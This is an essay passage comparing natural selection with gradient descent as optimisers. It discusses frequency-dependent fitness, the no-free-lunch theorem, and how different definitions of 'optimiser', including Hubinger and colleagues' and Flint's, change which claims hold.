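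However, the theorem covers only the change in mean fitness that comes from the new mix of types, with the fitness of each type held fixed. A type's fitness often changes, because it depends on how common each type is. Tall and short trees that compete for light are an example. If p is the share of tall trees, a tall tree might leave 1.2 − 0.3p offspring and a short one 1.1 − 0.3p. Tall trees always leave more offspring than short ones, so they spread until no short ones are left. But each extra tall tree shades all the others, so the mean number of offspring falls from 1.1 to 0.9, and natural selection alone turns a growing forest into a shrinking one.

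Fisher's theorem still holds here. When half the trees are tall, mean fitness is 1 and one generation raises their share to 52.5%. The change in the mix adds 0.0025 to mean fitness, as the theorem predicts, but the extra shade subtracts 0.0075, so mean fitness falls by 0.005.

We could choose a different objective for the forest, such as height, but some populations have no objective. Suppose type A displaces type B, B displaces C, and C displaces A. No measure of the population can rise with every replacement, because a full cycle returns the population to its starting state. The frequencies of the three throat colours in male side-blotched lizards cycle roughly like this. Yudkowsky accepts that a population going through such a cycle isn't optimising.

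A more sweeping objection is that fitness is only a record of what happened. If the fittest mice are defined as those that left the most offspring, saying that the fittest left the most offspring explains nothing. The same reasoning can make anything count as an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues note that even a brick succeeds perfectly at behaving like a brick, and *Defining optimization* mentions the argument that any system was optimising for the result it produced.

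Biologists can avoid the circularity by defining fitness as the number of offspring an animal with certain traits can expect in certain surroundings. Someone who knows how fast mice lose heat could predict before the cold arrives that longer fur will spread, and that prediction could be wrong. Fitness then summarises causes such as heat loss and hunger. It still plays a different role from a loss function, because nothing in nature computes it.

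Yudkowsky counts something as an optimisation process if knowing its goal improves predictions enough to justify assuming it has one. By that test, selection among the mice has an objective, since "fur will approach 14 mm" predicts the outcome from many starting points, but selection among the lizards does not. Whether natural selection has an objective therefore depends on the population and its surroundings.

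### Effects that no coded objective includes

Even where fitness can serve as an objective, it covers far more than any formula a programmer writes. Longer fur keeps a mouse warm, but it takes protein to grow, holds parasites, dries slowly after rain and changes how visible the mouse is to owls. Natural selection responds to all of these effects at once, and to others that no biologist has thought of. A simulation that scored mice only on heat loss would keep selecting for longer fur well past the length at which natural selection stops favouring it.

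Some people think it is a mistake to compare evolution with SGD as algorithms, because physical evolution isn't a program that someone could swap for a better one. It acts on anything that makes copies of itself, including copied computer code. This is a fair objection to treating evolutionary algorithms as small versions of nature, but natural selection still doesn't respond to every effect a trait has. An effect matters only if it changes how many copies its carriers leave, and chance outweighs effects that are small relative to one divided by the population size. Damage that falls equally on every member of a population, like the shade in the forest, doesn't hold a trait back.

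The boundary also isn't simply between nature and computers, because an evolutionary algorithm's score can be a simple formula and still depend on physical effects that nobody has modelled. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a real chip to tell two tones apart, scoring each design on the chip itself. Some cells in the final circuit had no wired path to the output, but the circuit worked worse when Thompson disabled them.

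In ordinary gradient training, a network's effects influence its updates only if they change the computed loss. A network that uses more electricity than another gets no penalty unless someone adds a term for electricity use to the loss. Companies then compare finished models on price, speed and reputation, so AI development as a whole responds to more effects than the gradient does.

### No free lunch

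Any ranking of search methods also depends on the problems they are used to solve. The best-known result of this kind is the no free lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997. It applies when the sets of candidates and possible scores are finite and every way of assigning scores to candidates is equally likely. Under these conditions, any two methods that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well on average after any given number of evaluations.

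With three candidates that can each score 0 or 1, there are eight possible objectives. One method always tests candidates 1 and 2. Another tests candidate 2 first and uses its score to choose between the other two. Each finds a score of 1 within two tests on six of the eight objectives. Using the first score doesn't help the second method because, across all eight objectives, the scores of tested candidates give no information about the scores of untested ones. For the same reason, a search that always moves towards worse scores does as well on average as one that moves towards better ones.

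One of SGD and evolution can still be better than the other in practice, because almost all of the objectives in the average are random lists of scores. For 30 on/off switches, such a list has about a billion independent entries. The loss of a real network comes from a short program and a data set, and small changes to the weights usually change it only a little. On problems where nearby candidates tend to have similar scores, some methods are better than others.

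The no-free-lunch theorem counts only evaluations, not the computation a method does between them. It assumes that a search method uses only the scores from those evaluations, but backpropagation also uses the steps of the calculation that produces the score. The theorem also assumes a fixed objective, which the forest and the lizards don't have. Wolpert and Macready later showed that when candidates compete against each other, some methods can be better than others across all problems.

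The same difficulty applies to measures of general ability. Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that weights an agent's performance across many environments, and Hibbard (2008) proved a no free lunch result for a finite version of it. Unless some environments count for more than others, such a measure can't separate good agents from bad ones.

A claim that gradient descent is better than evolution therefore needs to specify a class of problems. As earlier sections showed, a gradient reduces the work by a factor of about d in the worst case on smooth convex functions with d parameters, but it helps little in learning the parity of a large hidden set of bits. For choices between whole operations in a program, a gradient may not exist.

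### Which claims depend on the definition

Those three findings hold under every definition, because they describe evaluations and results without using the word "optimiser". It also holds under every definition that small mutations match gradient steps on average on a fixed, smooth function, as does the modest claim that training a system for a goal need not give it that goal.

Other claims hold under only one definition. If power is measured in bits relative to a shared baseline, SGD and ES are equally powerful whenever they reach the same loss. This no longer holds if the measure also counts the resources each method uses. Natural selection is a stronger optimiser than a training run if strength means surviving damage to the optimisation process itself. A plant does not count as an optimiser only if the definition requires an internal search.

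The claim that evolution is an optimiser that produced other optimisers with goals of their own mixes two definitions. Human brains fit the definition given by Hubinger and colleagues, because people compare plans by what they want. Natural selection fits that definition only approximately, and fits Flint's better. But Flint's definition also covers the trees and mice that natural selection produced, so it doesn't make humans a special case. Humans differ from trees and mice in that they can represent a goal and search for ways to reach it, and natural selection does neither.
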